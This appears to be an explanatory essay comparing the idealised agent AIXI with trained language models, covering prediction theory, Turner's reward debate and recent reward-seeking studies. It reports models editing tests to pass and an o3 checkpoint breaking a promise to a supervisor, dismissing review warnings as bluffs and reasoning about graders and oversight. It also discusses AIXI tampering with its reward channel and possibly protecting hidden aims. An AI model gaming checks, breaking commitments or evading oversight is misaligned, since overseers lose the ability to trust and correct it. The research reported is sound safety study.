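A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Its behaviour comes from training, not from an equation like the one that defines AIXI. Engineers first train it to predict text, then usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which a program, another model or a person scores its outputs. An argument about AIXI therefore applies to a trained model only where training has produced something that works like the corresponding part of AIXI.

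### The far end of a scale

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and later revised, uses AIXI as the endpoint of machine intelligence. Hutter, Legg, Orseau and Wyeth are among its authors. The paper places systems on a scale inspired by Legg and Hutter's score. Human-level general intelligence matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all cognitive tasks. The paper does not calculate any scores, but uses the scale to treat intelligence as a continuum and argue that it can extend far above the human level.

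They claim that AIXI explains what a general agent has to do, and sets a limit on how little data any intelligent system can learn from. They also admit that modern AI has not come mainly from Universal AI theory, and that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of usefulness in ours. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough for engineers to work out how to build a modern engine. The comparison is too generous to AIXI in one respect, because no heat engine can beat the thermodynamic limit, but a specialised program can beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, as the DeepMind authors point out. AIXI is sure to win only on average, across a wide enough range of tasks.

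AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, so it corresponds to a neural network's design and training method together. A trained language model should be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data.

### Why predicting text resembles Solomonoff induction

In the first phase of training, the network reads text and gives a probability to each possible next symbol. If it gives the actual next symbol probability *p*, its loss is −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total loss.

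Standard coding methods can use a predictor's probabilities to store a text in about as many bits as the predictor's total loss on that text, so a network that predicts better also compresses better. Solomonoff's bound for deterministic sequences limits this total loss.

There is a closer connection. Suppose that each training sequence comes from a source ν, drawn at random with probability *w*<sub>ν</sub>, and let ξ be the weighted mixture of these sources. The expected loss of a predictor ρ is then

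$$L(\rho)=H(\xi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

The first term is the loss that no predictor can avoid, because the data involve chance. The second is the expected number of extra bits needed to encode the data with ρ instead of ξ. It is zero only if ρ makes the same predictions as ξ, so the network with the lowest possible loss predicts exactly as a Bayesian mixture would, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

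For example, suppose three quarters of the sequences come from a fair coin and one quarter from a coin that always lands heads. The best estimate of the probability of heads is 5/8 for the first flip, 19/22 (about 0.86) after three heads, and 1/2 once a tail appears. A network that has learned to output these probabilities adjusts its predictions to each sequence while its weights stay fixed. This could explain how language models pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt.

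If the data came from all computable sources, weighted by simplicity, the best predictor would be Solomonoff's. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to approach this case by training networks on the output of universal machines running random programs of limited length and running time. They conclude that these data are a valuable training resource and that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from them. Because of these limits, the target is a bounded version of Solomonoff's mixture.

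An ordinary language model is trained to weight each source by how much of the training text comes from it, not by the length of its program. English spelling therefore has a very large weight even though it is complicated, while a simple rule that nobody has written about may have almost none. *From AGI to ASI* describes this kind of training as a limited approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. That reasonably describes the direction of progress, but results that depend on weighting by program length do not carry over to a model trained on human writing.

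### The price of a small error

Real networks only come close to the lowest possible loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what this costs. Let η be the number of bits by which a network's total expected loss exceeds the mixture's. They prove that in an environment μ with weight *w*<sub>μ</sub>, the total expected squared error is at most

$$\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right)$$

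The factor in front is about 1.1. For an environment with a weight of one in a million, an exact mixture has a cap of about 22. An excess loss of only 0.01 bits raises the cap to about 11,000.

The caution in the proof is justified, because a network can predict badly in a rare environment with little effect on its expected loss. Suppose an opening has probability one in a million under the mixture but is certain in one rare, deterministic environment with two symbols. If the network's next 10,000 predictions after this opening are replaced with a probability of 1/2 for each symbol, each replacement adds at most one bit of loss. Since the opening occurs in one in a million sequences, the expected loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. In the rare environment, however, all 10,000 predictions are no better than chance, and each has a squared error of 1/2, for a total of 5,000.

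The extra error, averaged over environments by their training weights, is only of the order of η. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why models do well on benchmarks overall but fail badly on rare tasks. Their theorem shows that a low average loss is compatible with such failures, but a real network may not have them, because what it learns from common tasks may help with rare ones. They also give a reason to add training examples for important but rare tasks. If no environment is more than *C* times as common in use as in training, the bound grows only with log *C* + *C*η.

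AIXI's design would turn a predictor into an agent by adding explicit planning. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open how far today's agent software and reinforcement learning provide that planning. It lists robust planning, continual learning and very long contexts among the weaknesses of current models.

### Turner's objection

Before each action, AIXI calculates how much reward it can expect. The alignment researcher Alex Turner denies that networks trained by reinforcement learning learn to do the same. His *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

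His case starts from what reward does during training. In one of the simplest methods, when the network takes action *a* after history *h* and receives a reward *r*, the training program changes the weights θ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

where π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *h*) is the probability that the network gave to the action and α is a small number that sets the size of the change. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations. In AIXI's equation, *r* is part of the calculation that picks the action. Here it appears only in the rule for changing the network, and the network itself may never represent it.

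In the two-button world, a network that almost always presses L receives a reward of 1/2 each time and becomes even more likely to press L. Unlike AIXI with three steps left, it never calculates that R might be worth trying.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led to the rubbish being binned, such as recognising litter and picking it up. If the robot later understands the button well enough to consider pressing it, it can predict that doing so would train it to press again and to care less about rubbish. A robot that aims to get rubbish into the bin therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, whereas AIXI, which maximises reward, would press it.

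He anticipates the reply that training selects for high reward, and answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Evolution selected for the spread of genes without producing people who want above all to spread their genes. Some learning methods provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the learner tries everything, which would soon kill a real agent.

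Turner accepts that AIXI would kill its users and then wirehead forever, but he considers this irrelevant to alignment in practice because, as far as he knows, real reinforcement learning does not approach AIXI in the limit.

He later added a note that the essay addresses methods like the one in the formula, which learn no model of the world. He also expected agents to have weak, secondary values concerned with reward. He pointed out the most important gap himself: he had not analysed networks that begin as language models. Such a network has been trained on text about graders, rewards and cheating before it receives its first reward, so it can already have thoughts about reward that further training could strengthen.

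### How training could favour the pursuit of reward

Paul Christiano replied in the comments on Turner's essay that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task. Training would then favour the reward-seeking policy over time.

Suppose the best work also gets the best score on 95 tasks out of 100, but the tests for the other five contain a mistake, so only a wrong answer passes. A network that aims at the task earns 95, and one that aims at the score earns 100. If the tests had no mistakes, both would earn 100 and their rewards would not distinguish them. Christiano calls a perfect match between the best work and the best score an extremely strong condition. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, adds that if people rate a network's answers, the network can almost always score slightly higher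 by working out which answer they will rate highest.

Steve Byrnes takes a middle position and would weaken Turner's claim to say that the agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. The argument supports this weaker version. Other features of training may favour a network that aims at the task even though it earns slightly less, and a capable agent may deliberately avoid experiences that would change its aims. Whether the five flawed tasks make a network aim for its score depends on how often it tries the wrong answer during training and what it is thinking about when it does.

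Whether AIXI predicts a trained system's behaviour also depends on the learning method. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs. The clearest case is a system that searches through plans and ranks them by predicted reward, as the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI does. Turner's objection is strongest for a network that acts without such a search.

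### Cheating, and thinking about the grader

A network can exploit a flawed score, for example by editing the tests instead of fixing the program, without having any concept of reward. A habit of skipping difficult tests would be enough. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6 per cent of cases. R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with added reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. This suggests that reinforcement learning encouraged cheating in one family of models, though the survey warns against pooling such rates, which depend on the task and the software around the model. The rates also do not show what either model was aiming at.

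The written reasoning that many models produce before they answer gives more direct evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied OpenAI's o3 model during reinforcement learning that preceded any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. More general reasoning about scoring and oversight also increased, on both ability and alignment tests, and longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

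Over the same period, the rate of successful cheating in training stayed very low, so a model can think a great deal about its grader without exploiting it. The forum post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* stresses this finding and questions OpenAI's interpretation of the transcripts. After further training, in a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 per cent of runs in the late checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to 2.7 per cent in the released one, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model acquired better motives or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

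*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests models where the two possible aims conflict. The prompt asks for one kind of number, while a hint elsewhere in it suggests that the grader rewards another. The late checkpoint of o3 followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released model. It sometimes did so even after an explicit warning that people would review its reasoning, and it often dismissed the warning as a bluff.

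### Changing what the model believes about its grader

A model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect it is being tested and change its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoids this by changing the model's beliefs through training. The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on roughly 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The documents never describe a model acting on these preferences.

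If the grader alone had a stated preference, the model might assume that users shared it and follow it for the users' sake. When the grader's and users' preferences are opposed, a difference between the copies shows which of them influences the model more.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party. With the grader-pleasing model, for instance, swapping the preferences of the grader and users changed the rate of one coding style by 81 percentage points on short tasks. But the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks, which the researchers attribute to how they trained it. It is therefore safer to compare versions of one model than to judge a single version.

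Across four checkpoints of o3 from before its safety training, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The influence of the other three relative to one another changed much less.

The most striking test concerns honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other copy's it is the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

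| Checkpoint of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents. The documents' main effect was therefore to make it honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though its leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. The log-falsification test showed a similar pattern.

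The method also links cheating to the wider pursuit of approval. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to collect rewards by altering test files. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, against 33 in the original, and 15 points in the model based on Kimi K2.5, against 2 in the original. The documents did not mention altering tests, so the models had learned more than how to alter tests.

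These results count against the idea that thoughts about reward stay marginal in trained networks. The late checkpoint, at least on these tasks, put the grader's wishes ahead of the developer's, which comes close to meeting Turner's own test for a reward optimiser. But the evidence that such thoughts grow during training comes from a single training run of one family of models, and mostly from short coding tasks.

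### Final value or means to an end

A model may please its grader because it values approval for its own sake, or because it wants to protect some other aim and a low score could lead its developers to change it. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and their experiments cannot distinguish between them.

Commenters on the toy environment disagree about whether o3's behaviour can show what the model wanted. One argues that a model with a hidden aim would not cheat so openly, so the late checkpoint probably wanted only the reward for the current task. The researcher who built the test replies that the model had not yet had safety training, so it had not been penalised for cheating openly. A model with longer-term aims might have learned the same habit because it worked, so he concludes that "we can't tell what it is". His reply is convincing for this checkpoint, and the same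 doubt applies to any model whose training has not penalised open cheating.

A network could also have learned many separate habits of checking what a grader rewards, each useful on some kind of task, without having a single final value. To establish that a model has reward as a final value in AIXI's sense, an experiment would have to show the model giving up everything else for reward, including in situations unlike its training, and none of these experiments shows that.

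### Part by part

The comparison looks different for each part of AIXI:

| | AIXI | Current language-model agent | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | All computable environments, weighted by program length | Learned predictions, shaped by how common things are in the training data | Roughly Bayesian prediction on common material, with no assurance on rare material |
| Planning | Full search through possible futures | Learned habits and written reasoning, sometimes with an added search | Very little, unless the system really does search for high reward |
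| Objective | Total reward, fixed by the equation | Whatever aims training produced, which may include high scores | The tampering argument, if the model pursues its score and plans far enough ahead |
| Boundary | Outside the world and impossible to alter | Runs on hardware in the world, and developers can retrain it | AIXI's blindness to its own hardware does not carry over |

AIXI's exploration results show how large the gap in planning is between AIXI and language models. The results follow from AIXI calculating the value of information exactly, and nothing in a language model's training ensures that it does this even approximately.

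The forum post *AGI will have learnt utility functions* presents AIXI as the standard example of an agent whose abilities are built around a fixed utility function. In a neural network, the same weights hold its abilities and whatever aims it has, so more training can change both at once. Like other exploratory engineering, the argument that AIXI would seize its reward channel is still sound as a claim about what would happen if its assumptions held. If tests show that a particular model pursues its score, the argument gives a reason to keep the scoring out of the model's reach. It gives less reason to expect elaborate schemes, because training that scores one task at a time favours a high score on that task. A model that wanted only this would resemble AIXI with a short horizon, which takes an easy route to the reward but does not work to secure it for the long term.

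Reasoning from AIXI misleads most where it treats the agent as separate from its world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* shows that, by one measure of adaptation, an agent inside its world does worse than it could if it ever stops learning. AIXI learns for as long as it lives, but most current models have fixed weights once training ends. Nobody can retrain AIXI, so it never has a reason to please a grader in order to keep its present aims, whereas a trained model can have one. Someone who reasoned only from AIXI would take o3's broken promises as a sign that it wanted reward, and would overlook the possibility that it was protecting another aim.
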